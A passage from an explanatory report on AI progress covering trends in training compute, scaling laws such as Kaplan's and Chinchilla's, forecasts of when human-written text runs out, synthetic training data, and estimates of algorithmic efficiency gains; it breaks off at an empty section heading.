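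Sevilla and colleagues thought OpenAI had fitted a single line to two groups of models, so the jump to the group of larger models looked like faster growth. But they had sorted the models by intuition, justified the split afterwards with a statistical threshold, and weren't confident in the split. In 2024 Epoch AI instead followed the ten largest models at each date.

One system, AlphaGo Zero, also had a large effect on these estimates. OpenAI calculated that AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from October 2017, used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, or about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI's database now lists 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 200 times less. The two figures may cover different parts of the work, since most of the program's compute went into simulating the games it trained on. OpenAI's figure implies that compute doubled every 3.4 months between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI's figure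 implies a doubling every 5.8 months, which is in line with later estimates.

The old figure for AlphaGo Zero later made growth in compute appear to stop. Alex Lyzhov wrote in 2021 that GPT-3 had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, and concluded that the doubling time had risen to more than two years. On the current figures, GPT-3 used nearly 500 times as much. Google's 2016 translation system also implies a doubling time of about 3.5 months since AlexNet, so the AlphaGo Zero figure doesn't fully explain the 2018 result. But the estimate for the translation system includes the guessed factor of 32.

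Recent growth rates also depend on which models are counted. According to Epoch AI, training compute for notable language models grew by a factor of 9.5 a year between 2017 and 2024, because language models started with far less compute than the largest game and vision systems. They caught up around mid-2020, and compute for the largest language models has since grown by a factor of about five a year.

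### What the 2018 trend implied for 2025

Grok 4 came out 153 months after AlexNet. At one doubling every 3.4 months, compute would have doubled 45 times:

4.7 × 10^17 × 2^(153/3.4) ≈ 1.65 × 10^31 FLOP

Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 33,000 times less than the 2018 trend implied. The trend was already 200 times too high when GPT-3 appeared in May 2020. Training compute actually doubled every 5.1 months from AlexNet to Grok 4, and the modest error in the 2018 growth rate compounded quickly.

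Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost around $500 million. At the same price per operation, a run large enough to stay on the 2018 trend would have cost about $17 trillion. In 2018, OpenAI estimated that the world spent $1 trillion a year on computer hardware. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) correctly argued in July 2018 that growth at this pace would soon become unaffordable.

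OpenAI wrote that costs would eventually limit growth, but that the trend might continue for "several more years" and that it would be a mistake to be confident of a slowdown in the short term. It did not predict that the trend would last until 2025. If current estimates are correct, the trend did not last even several more years.

The growth rate Epoch AI proposed in 2024 has been much more accurate. Starting from GPT-3, growth of four to five times a year gives between 3.7 × 10^26 and 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP for July 2025. Grok 4, which appeared more than a year after the analysis, falls inside that range. However, this is only one model, from a company that was spending unusually heavily on a single run.

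### Why developers bought more compute

Kaplan and colleagues gave developers a way to predict what more compute would do for a language model. They measured its loss, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. With a well-chosen model size and enough data, the loss followed a scaling law, an empirical formula that relates a model's error to its compute, parameters and data:

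loss = (C₀ / C)^0.050

C is training compute, and C₀ is a constant, about 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP for the text used in the study. Because the exponent is small, loss falls slowly as compute grows. Ten times as much compute cuts the loss by 11%, a thousand times as much cuts it by 29%, and halving it takes about a million times as much. By this formula, a model trained with 10^20 FLOP would give the correct token a probability of about 7%, as a geometric mean over many tokens. With GPT-3's training compute, the probability would be 17%.

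These returns were predictable, even if they may look poor. A company could train a series of small models, fit the curve, and estimate the result of a large run before paying for it. The network's design mattered little by comparison. For example, changing the ratio of its width to its depth 40-fold barely affected the loss. The law held over eight orders of magnitude in compute with no sign of flattening, although Kaplan and colleagues noted that it must flatten eventually. Later research revised their advice on how to divide compute between parameters and data, but still supported scaling up.

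OpenAI published "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" in January 2020 and GPT-3 four months later. The largest model in the paper had 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion, making it more than 100 times larger than any model used to fit the paper's scaling curve.

The law can't explain the whole decade of growth. Epoch AI found that the compute of frontier models had already grown by a factor of 6.9 a year from 2010 to June 2020, with much of that growth in games and vision. Epoch suggests, though not confidently, that early experiments were small compared with the hardware available, so researchers could scale up quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters. Loss is also an average over all kinds of text, and the law can't predict which exam questions or programming tasks a model will be able to do once its loss falls by another 11%.

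### More chips, longer runs and better chips

A training run can use more compute with more chips, faster chips or more time. OpenAI's data on AlexNet and Xception, a Google image network from 2016, show how these three factors multiply.

| | AlexNet (2012) | Xception (2016) | Increase | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2 | 60 | 30 times | 50% |
| Running time | 5.5 days | 30 days | 5.5 times | 25% |
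| Peak speed per chip (operations per second) | 1.58 × 10^12 | 8.5 × 10^12 | 5.4 times | 25% |
| Total compute | | | about 880 times | 100% |

Each factor's share is its logarithm divided by the sum of all three logarithms. Epoch AI uses the same calculation to break down the trend across many models. The calculation leaves out utilisation, which, according to Epoch AI, grew by a factor of only about 1.1 a year in the 22 models with data and would account for about 7% of the growth.

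For recent years, the growth in training compute is easier to break down by what developers paid for. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of buying the hardware for the largest run has roughly tripled each year, while the run's compute has grown 4.6-fold. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. That leaves a factor of about 1.2 a year, most of it probably from longer runs. On this rough split, higher spending on hardware accounts for 72% of the growth, more cost-effective chips for 17%, and longer runs for 11%.

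A longer run also costs more, because it uses more of the chips' working life. Multiplying 3 by 1.18, the unrounded factor for longer runs, gives about 3.5, which matches the yearly rise in training cost on Epoch AI's dashboard. The figures cover different periods, so the close match is partly luck.

In 2018, OpenAI believed that the hardware for the largest training runs cost single-digit millions of dollars. By 2025, companies were building clusters that cost on the order of $10 billion. If the 2018 figure was $5 million, this increase is equivalent to roughly tripling every year.

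### How much computing power is available

The performance per dollar of AI chips has grown 49% a year since 2023, after inflation, according to Epoch AI. It was almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to make up most new spending.

Epoch AI measures supply in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed, though it warns that real performance can differ. By this measure, the computing power sold each quarter has grown 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about six times in 2023, when companies rushed to buy the H100 after ChatGPT's release. If each dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing power every year, spending must have grown about 1.7 times a year. That fits the 70% yearly growth in capital spending at the largest cloud companies. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically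 significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips.

By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. Supply has grown quickly since. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped Google TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If one training run could use the whole site at a third of peak speed, it would match the compute used to train GPT-3 in about ten minutes and Grok 4 in 12 days. Meta expects its Hyperion site to be more than twice as large as Colossus 2 by January 2028.

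Access to this computing power is very unequal. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

Universities have fallen far behind companies in training compute. In 2012 AlexNet, from the University of Toronto, used almost as much compute as Google's largest system of that year. In 2014 the University of Oxford's VGG16 used 25 times less than the largest model. In 2023 FinGPT-13B, the largest model from universities alone in Epoch AI's database, used about 300 times less than Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Some university models came closer, such as GLM-130B, which the database credits to Tsinghua University and which was within a factor of eight of the largest model of 2022. Sevilla and colleagues suggest that around 2015 corporations'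 larger budgets let them break away from the earlier trend.

The leading companies have also expanded faster than the industry. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's capacity grew from the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. It roughly quadrupled each year, while the world's total roughly tripled in 2025. A company can grow faster than the total only until it has most of the available chips.

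### When the best model is no longer the largest

GPT-5 scored higher on the ECI than any earlier model, but it probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released just over five months earlier. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to reinforcement learning and other post-training, which follows pretraining.

Until 2024 most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. The methods behind reasoning models then made extra post-training far more useful. In a rough example from Epoch, a developer spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. With the new methods, the same $2 million of post-training could reach similar performance after only $20 million of pretraining. The saving varies between benchmarks, and Epoch based its estimate on limited data.

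OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks the company lacked the time, because experiments on larger models take longer and competitors were releasing better coding models. Post-training at that scale would also have needed more good training tasks than OpenAI had.

GPT-5 was part of a wider change. Most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Fivefold annual growth would have meant a 56-fold increase over that period. Grok 4 followed the compute trend, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. The faster rise in the ECI since 2024 therefore can't have come mainly from larger final training runs. Better methods, post-training and inference must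 have contributed more.

Post-training compute can't grow rapidly for long without raising total training compute. By one estimate that Epoch cites, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pretraining compute, it would equal pretraining compute after eight months, and further increases would then raise the total substantially.

The final training run is also a shrinking share of the compute used to develop a model. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute, including final runs, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, even as its main model used less training compute. Epoch also notes that a large model can generate training data for a smaller one, and nobody has settled whether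 the smaller model's total should include the larger model's training compute.

Training compute does not include the computing power used for inference. Capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in the year to November 2026, according to Epoch AI, compared with 2.6 times for raw computing power. Epoch AI's index of inference performance also accounts for memory and communication between chips, which limit how fast a model can produce answers. Some of this inference is now used for research. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was recently doubling about once a month.

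In September 2025, Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI would have more chips and would learn to use post-training at a larger scale. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra a year later, but outsiders will find the prediction hard to check because Epoch has had only limited data on the training compute of closed frontier models since early 2025.

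## Records of training data

The tokens in the formula for training compute, 6 × parameters × tokens, are the training data. A developer with more computing power can use it to train a larger model, train on more data, or both. Most developers chose larger models until 2022, when an experiment at DeepMind persuaded them to use more data. Companies can manufacture more chips, but the supply of text that people have already written is limited.

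### From labelled pictures to trillions of tokens

In 2014, vision systems learned from pictures that people had labelled for the purpose, such as the 1.2 million photographs in the ImageNet challenge. By 2021, developers were collecting pictures from the web with their existing captions. These captions cost almost nothing, though many were vague or wrong. Epoch AI lists 400 million training examples for OpenAI's CLIP and 1.6 billion for Google's ALIGN, which is over 1,000 times the ImageNet figure.

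Language models could already learn from unlabelled text, and One Billion Word, a corpus from December 2013, gave researchers a shared test for them. GPT-2 learned from WebText, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Our World in Data puts the size of WebText at 4 billion tokens, and Epoch AI puts it at 11 billion. WebText took up about 40 gigabytes, which is about 10 billion tokens at roughly four bytes each, so Epoch AI's figure is probably closer.

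The token counts for GPT-3 and Chinchilla in the table below come from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022). The figure for Llama 4 Scout comes from Meta's model card, reproduced in Microsoft Azure's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*. The last two figures come from DeepSeek and from Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*.

| Dataset or model | Developer | Date | Size |
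|---|---|---|---|
| One Billion Word | Google | December 2013 | 1 billion words |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | about 11 billion tokens |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 300 billion tokens |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | March 2022 | 1.4 trillion tokens |
| Llama 3 | Meta | April 2024 | 15 trillion tokens |
| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | April 2025 | about 40 trillion tokens, including images |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | April 2025 | 36 trillion tokens |
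| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | April 2026 | over 32 trillion tokens |
| LongCat-2.0 | Meituan | June 2026 | over 35 trillion tokens |

From One Billion Word to Qwen3, treating words and tokens as equal, the size grew 36,000-fold in 11.4 years:

(36 × 10^12 / 10^9)^(1/11.4) ≈ 2.5 times a year

Growth is 3.7 times a year when measured from GPT-2, 2.6 from GPT-3, and only 1.7 from Google's 2016 translation system. The last rate is low because Epoch AI lists 390 billion training examples for that system, more than GPT-3 was trained on four years later. The 390 billion figure is probably as rough as the estimate of the system's training compute.

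Published growth rates vary just as much. Epoch AI puts the growth of language datasets at 3.7 times a year, while Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, calculated 2.4 times a year from about 80 models. An earlier analysis, *Trends in training dataset sizes*, found 1.6 times a year (0.2 orders of magnitude) for language and 1.3 times for vision. The rates differ partly because they describe typical models as well as the largest. Up to about 2019, Epoch AI's list includes many language models trained on standard test collections of one or two million words. When researchers stopped publishing such models, the average rose even if the largest datasets grew no faster.

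Llama 4 Scout's 40 trillion tokens appears to be the largest total that any developer has published. Epoch AI lists 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but OpenAI never published that number. Epoch AI probably calculated it from the model's estimated training compute, since dividing that compute by six times the 5.1 billion parameters the model uses per token gives about 160 trillion.

OpenAI published the number of training tokens for GPT-3 but not for GPT-4, and Google did not publish it for Gemini Ultra. Villalobos and colleagues guessed from training compute that GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra were each trained on about 13 trillion tokens. Our World in Data gives nearly the same number for GPT-4, but Epoch AI gives 4.9 trillion. The difference may come from text repeated during training, since Our World in Data (2026) says Epoch AI's measure counts each example only once. Epoch AI's list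 has no entry for Anthropic's Claude models.

Several developers that let anyone download their models also keep the total amount of training data secret. *Synthetic pretraining tracker* (Tramel, 2026) lists xAI, Mistral, Cohere and AI21 Labs for models released in 2024. Alibaba gave an exact figure for Qwen3 but described the data for its successor, Qwen3.5, only as "trillions of vision-language tokens". Developers that publish a total may still disclose little about what the data contains. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* gives Meta a score of zero on disclosure of the main public datasets behind Llama 4.

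### How much data a model needs

Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to put most of their extra compute into model size. For ten times the compute, they recommended 5.5 times as many parameters but only 1.8 times as much data. Developers largely followed this advice. Microsoft and Nvidia's MT-NLG, from 2021, had three times as many parameters as GPT-3 but was trained on slightly less text.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested this advice by training over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. In one set of runs they fixed nine compute budgets and tried models of many sizes on each. Within a budget, a small model can read a lot of text and a large one only a little, and the loss was lowest somewhere in between. They also trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and noted which run had the lowest loss at every level of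 compute. Finally, they fitted an equation to the results:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The other two terms are the extra loss from having too few parameters and too little data.

DeepMind's own model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Under the fitted values, its limited size added only about 0.05 to its loss, while its limited data added 0.25.

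All three methods agreed that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate, so ten times the compute should make each about three times as large. The usual rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter. Combined with the formula for training compute C, it gives

tokens ≈ √(20 × C / 6)

For GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP, this comes to a trillion tokens and 50 billion parameters, instead of the 300 billion tokens and 175 billion parameters GPT-3 used.

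Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, compared with Gopher's 60.0%, and did better in 51 of the 57 subjects. Chinchilla's larger training set may have contained more of the test questions, but the gains appeared across many kinds of test. DeepMind had only these two runs to compare at full scale.

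The earlier advice was wrong partly because of the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the parameters. Developers normally lower it over a run so that the model can settle. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run, so a model measured partway through had not settled and looked worse than it would have after a short run with its own schedule. This understated how well a model could do with little data, which made the best amount of data seem to grow more slowly with compute than it does.

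The new work also contained a mistake. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated from their fitted equation that the best number of parameters grows in proportion to compute raised to some power, and gave an interval of only 0.454 to 0.455 for that power. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), which tried to replicate the fit, found such intervals implausibly narrow. The main result doesn't depend on that interval, because the other two methods gave powers of 0.49 and 0.50.

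### Why developers go far beyond 20 tokens per parameter

Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 214 tokens per parameter, about ten times the Chinchilla ratio of 20. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, was trained on 60,000 tokens per parameter. These choices are consistent with Chinchilla because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, its ratio is best only for minimizing loss on a fixed training budget and leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards.

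Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, a third of what training on a token takes. A model has therefore used as much compute on answers as on training once it has generated three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For Chinchilla that would be 4.2 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models were producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or roughly 125 billion tokens. At that rate Chinchilla would reach that total in about a month. For a popular product, it makes sense to use extra compute to train a smaller model on more data, because every later answer then takes less compute.

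The ratio is also harder to interpret for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that Moonshot trained the model on 15.5 trillion tokens. That is about 15 tokens for each of its trillion parameters, but 484 for each of the 32 billion it uses for each token. The first figure is slightly below the ratio the Chinchilla rule recommends, and the second is far above it.

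### When human text might run out

The original 2022 Villalobos study projected that developers would use up high-quality text before 2026 and lower-quality text between 2030 and 2050. A 2024 revision replaced these dates with a single range of 2026 to 2032, with a median of 2028. By then researchers had found that models trained on carefully filtered web pages could perform as well as models trained on books and other curated sources, so a separate date for high-quality text made less sense.

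The revised estimate starts with the number of pages in Google's index, about 250 billion. An average page has 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up four bytes. These central values give a total of about 440 trillion tokens. When Villalobos and colleagues allowed for the uncertainty in each value, they got a median of 510 trillion and a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

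They then made two adjustments. Only 10–40% of the text is good enough to keep, and reading it several times is worth three to five times as much text. With the geometric middle of each range, the result is

510 trillion × 0.2 × 3.9 ≈ 400 trillion tokens

This matches the study's figure for the point where demand catches up with supply. Epoch AI's own summary of the study puts the stock at about 300 trillion.

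Villalobos and colleagues forecast demand for training data by averaging two projections. One continued the historical growth of 2.4 times a year, and the other applied the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to parameters to projected compute. If training sets grow 2.4 times a year from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, they will reach 400 trillion in early 2028. If developers use five times the Chinchilla ratio, they will need about √5, or 2.2, times as much data for the same compute and will reach 400 trillion about a year earlier.

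The assumption about repetition comes largely from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023), which found that up to four passes over the same text are almost as good as new text, and that the benefit then fades. Without repetition, the usable stock would be only about 100 trillion tokens, and the same growth would exhaust it around mid-2026.

Websites have begun to restrict crawlers. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined the sites behind several public training datasets, including C4. In a single year, new restrictions had closed off about 5% of all the text in C4 and 28% of the text from its most actively maintained sources. If training datasets grow 2.4-fold a year, losing 28% of the entire stock of text would bring exhaustion forward by less than five months. The greater harm is probably to quality and freshness, since the best-maintained sites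 are the most likely to restrict access. The restrictions work only if crawlers obey them, and they don't remove copies made earlier.

Social media and messages are another source. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that using them could delay the exhaustion of training data by about a year and a half, but they doubt that developers could use most of this text because of privacy, quality and ownership. According to its model card, Meta's Llama 4 was trained partly on public posts from Instagram and Facebook, which Meta owns, and on people's conversations with Meta AI.

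So far, published totals have fallen well behind the forecast. If the largest dataset had grown 2.4 times a year, it would have reached about 100 trillion tokens by June 2026, when Meituan reported just over 35 trillion. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic may be using more, so developers could still exhaust the available text by 2028. But the published totals suggest that developers found better uses for their money than training on the rest of the web.

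### Machine-written text and checked answers

Some of the most useful new datasets are tiny by comparison. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes turning GPT-3 into an assistant with about 13,000 prompts used to train it on good answers and another 33,000 for which people ranked the model's answers. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

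Paying people to write enough text for pretraining would be extremely expensive. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing eight hours a day could produce 70 trillion words in a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Developers have instead used models to generate text. Meta said it used no text from other language models to pretrain Llama 3.1 (July 2024), according to a quote in Tramel's table. Five months later, 40% of the training mixture for Microsoft's Phi-4 was synthetic and another 15% was rewritten web text. Arcee's Trinity Large was trained on 17 trillion tokens, over 8 trillion of them synthetic (*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, 2026). *K2-Horizon* (2026) lists data in which the collection of web and question-answering text makes up only about a quarter by file size. The rest is mostly worked mathematics, code, planning, games and rewrites.

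Much synthetic text starts from something a person wrote. To train Nemotron 3 Nano, Nvidia had another model rewrite good web pages in five ways, which produced 2.1 trillion tokens. Rewriting can't add facts that were in neither the page nor the rewriting model, but it shows the new model the same facts in more forms.

Reinforcement learning can teach a model something new when a computer can check its answers, because the results of those checks contain information the model didn't have before. A training environment gives the model a task, such as fixing a bug in a program, and the tools to work on it. The model makes many attempts, the environment tests them, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. *Kimi K2* describes training in both real and synthetic environments of this kind, and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes adding records of models using tools to the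 pretraining data.

The main evidence against synthetic text concerns models trained on other models' output over several generations. If one document in 1,000 mentions a fact, a random sample of 1,000 documents has a 37% chance of missing it, and a model trained on a sample without the fact can't reproduce it. Villalobos and colleagues cite experiments in which the output became steadily more uniform and unrealistic, and others in which adding human text reduced the damage. Developers add human text and filter the synthetic text, so the worst results probably don't describe current practice.

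Synthetic data has worked best in fields where answers are easy to check. AlphaGeometry, a DeepMind system for olympiad geometry problems, learned entirely from synthetic data. Evidence from general language models is weaker because they differ in many ways besides their use of synthetic data. High benchmark scores can also mislead. The Phi models, which rely heavily on synthetic text, were among those that did worse than their benchmark scores suggested when Zhang and colleagues gave them new arithmetic problems.

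Synthetic data may work partly because weaker models copy stronger ones, but copying doesn't seem to be necessary for strong results in mathematics. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that MAI-Thinking-1 did not learn from other companies' models, and it still scored 97.0% on a 2025 qualifying exam for the mathematical olympiad. It is much less clear whether synthetic data can replace human text in subjects such as history or law, where no program can check an essay.

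### What a token count leaves out

Even for plain text, token counts depend on how a developer divides the text. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a method that can combine several words into one token. The model's 12.5 trillion training tokens would be over 15 trillion under any of the other methods the paper compares. Image tokens also make totals harder to compare. Moonshot made Kimi K2.5 by training Kimi K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens of mixed text and images, which doubled the total number of tokens but not the amount of text. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) counts a developer as disclosing its data size only if it gives separate figures for each type of data.

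A token total also gives the same weight to a careful proof, a spam page and the fifth rewrite of an encyclopedia article, and it usually covers only pretraining. The 32 trillion tokens that DeepSeek reports for V4 exclude the later reinforcement learning, in which the company trained separate specialist models and combined what they had learned into one model. During reinforcement learning, a model can make thousands of different attempts at a single programming task, so the number of tasks and the quality of the tests matter more than the length of the text, but developers rarely publish information about either.

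## Experiments and estimates on algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed for a fixed result, such as a given benchmark score, as methods improve. If a score took 10^22 FLOP one year and 2 × 10^21 FLOP the next, algorithmic efficiency improved fivefold. Most measures compare only compute and results, so they also count gains from better training data. For that reason, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls this kind of progress "software progress" instead.

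Catch-up and frontier progress are different kinds of algorithmic progress. Catch-up is how quickly the compute needed for an existing capability falls, and anyone can estimate it from release dates, scores and compute figures. Frontier progress is how much further the best developers can get with the same compute because their methods improved. Measuring this directly would require training an old design with a modern budget, which hardly anyone would pay for.

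Catch-up can be faster because a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a method called distillation. DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT with 3% of BERT's training compute, but its training required an already trained BERT.

### Retraining networks to AlexNet's accuracy

The first widely used figure comes from an experiment at OpenAI. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, trained AlexNet and a series of later image networks from scratch on ImageNet. For each network they counted the operations it took to match AlexNet, whose five best guesses included the right label 79.1% of the time:

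compute = operations per picture × pictures per pass × passes through the data

EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet because it took 22 times fewer passes and used half as many operations in each. GoogLeNet took 11 times fewer passes than AlexNet, but each used 2.6 times as many operations. The 44-fold gain over seven years is equivalent to 1.7 times a year, with the required compute halving about every 16 months. Moore's law would have given an 11-fold gain over the same period.

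Small training choices affected the result. Lowering the learning rate smoothly instead of in sudden steps often raised a network's measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. AlexNet came within 0.3 points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes. If its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold, and the halving time only a month or two longer.

The choice of performance target matters more. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that algorithmic gains look small when the target is easy, because an old network can reach it with a little more compute. An old network might need an enormous amount of compute to reach a hard target, so nearly all the improvement looks algorithmic. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2022 that the compute needed for a fixed ImageNet result halved every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months (quoted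 in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, 2026).

### Estimates from existing language models

For language models, researchers first worked from published records instead of retraining anything. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, started from the Chinchilla equation, which predicts a model's loss from its parameters N and training tokens D. They replaced both with "effective" amounts that grow with time:

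effective N = N × exp(g₁ × t)

effective D = D × exp(g₂ × t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g₁ and g₂ are the yearly rates of improvement. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the compute needed for a fixed loss falls by a factor of exp(g₁ + g₂) each year. Across 231 models from 2012 to 2023, g₁ + g₂ came to 0.99, which means the compute needed fell by a factor of 2.7 each year, or halved every 8.4 months. The original 95% interval for the halving time was 4.5 to 14.3 months.

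The equation assumes that every developer's methods are equally good on a given date. Parker Whitfill showed that this assumption could badly bias the result and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower. Anson Ho, the study's first author, called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in his 2026 review for Epoch AI.

Later data confirm that the assumption is false. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It related scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, to training compute, release period and developer. Microsoft's models used compute about 60 times as efficiently as those of small developers, while DeepSeek's used it 2.3 times as efficiently. Even within one company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times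 as efficient as those at the 10th. Progress shared across developers raised efficiency only 7.5-fold over the whole period. That is about 3.5-fold a year, measured between the midpoints of the first and last release periods, which is close to the 2024 estimate.

Ho and colleagues tried another approach in 2025, using the capability scale behind the ECI. They assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as

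C = k × ln F + b

where k is the return on compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same C with ln F lower by Δb / k, so the required compute falls by a factor of exp(Δb / k).

To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within a family, which share a training recipe. The average was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 capability units. With that k, b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, after they had excluded distilled ones:

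exp(0.297 / 0.168) = exp(1.77) ≈ 6 times less compute a year

Only three families had enough data, all from Meta, with four models each. The result depends heavily on which one supplies k.

| Family | k | Yearly gain in b | Fall in compute per year (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 times (2–10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 times (1–10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 times (7–50) |

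Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it. That leaves a range of 1 to 50 times a year, which is compatible with anything from no progress to a 50-fold yearly fall in the compute needed for training.

### Why compute and methods are hard to separate

k is hard to estimate from frontier models because the newest are nearly always the largest too, which makes the effects of better methods and more compute hard to separate. The best models gained about 0.55 capability units a year while their training compute grew about fivefold. If k is 0.20, compute explains 0.32 units of the yearly gain and better methods explain the other 0.23, which implies that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell threefold each year. If k is 0.12, compute explains only 0.19 units, and the fall is twentyfold. Both values of k fit the frontier record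 equally well, and data from more frontier models that follow the same pattern would not help distinguish them.

Newer models tend to use more compute, so it would help to have data on exceptions, such as new models trained with little compute or old designs trained with a lot. Model families provide some of this variation, and the 809-model dataset provides more because it contains many small recent models. Mertens and colleagues use that dataset to attribute 80–90% of frontier performance to compute, partly because the compute of the top models in their data grew nearly 5,000-fold. This estimate is questionable because their best model from the first period is Llama 2 70B, although GPT-4 came out in that period and was far ahead of it.

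Starting from a weaker model exaggerates the growth in compute. With a 5,000-fold rise in compute and a 7.5-fold gain in shared efficiency, compute accounts for 81% of the combined improvement on a log scale. If compute had grown fivefold a year, it would have risen about 14-fold between the midpoints of the two periods. It would still be the larger cause, but its share would be 57%.

### How fast developers catch up

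MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures only catch-up progress, not progress at the frontier. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. The post uses Epoch AI's compute estimates for models released from March 2023 to September 2025 and the models' scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of a series of score thresholds, it finds the models that reached the threshold with less compute than any earlier model and fits a line through them.

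The median fall in required compute across thresholds was 16-fold per year. A weighted average, with weights the author chose by judgment, gave 57-fold, the source of the "60×" in the title. The difference comes largely from the threshold at a score of 45, where required compute appeared to fall 30,000-fold per year. Grok 3 reached that score first with a very large training run, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less compute. Without that threshold, the weighted average drops to about 25-fold.

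The median is therefore the better summary, but it is also flawed. Few models from before GPT-4 have both a score and a compute estimate, so GPT-4 appears as the first to pass the four lowest thresholds, including some that models trained with less compute had probably passed already. Developers may also have trained later models for the benchmarks, and many of these models reason at length before answering, which replaces some training compute with inference compute. MIRI settles on a rate of about 20× per year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

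Catch-up this fast is compatible with slower progress at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues attributed most frontier gains to scale, but they also found that the compute needed to reach a low fixed score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold among major developers. When they included small developers, it fell close to 8,000-fold.

### Removing innovations one at a time

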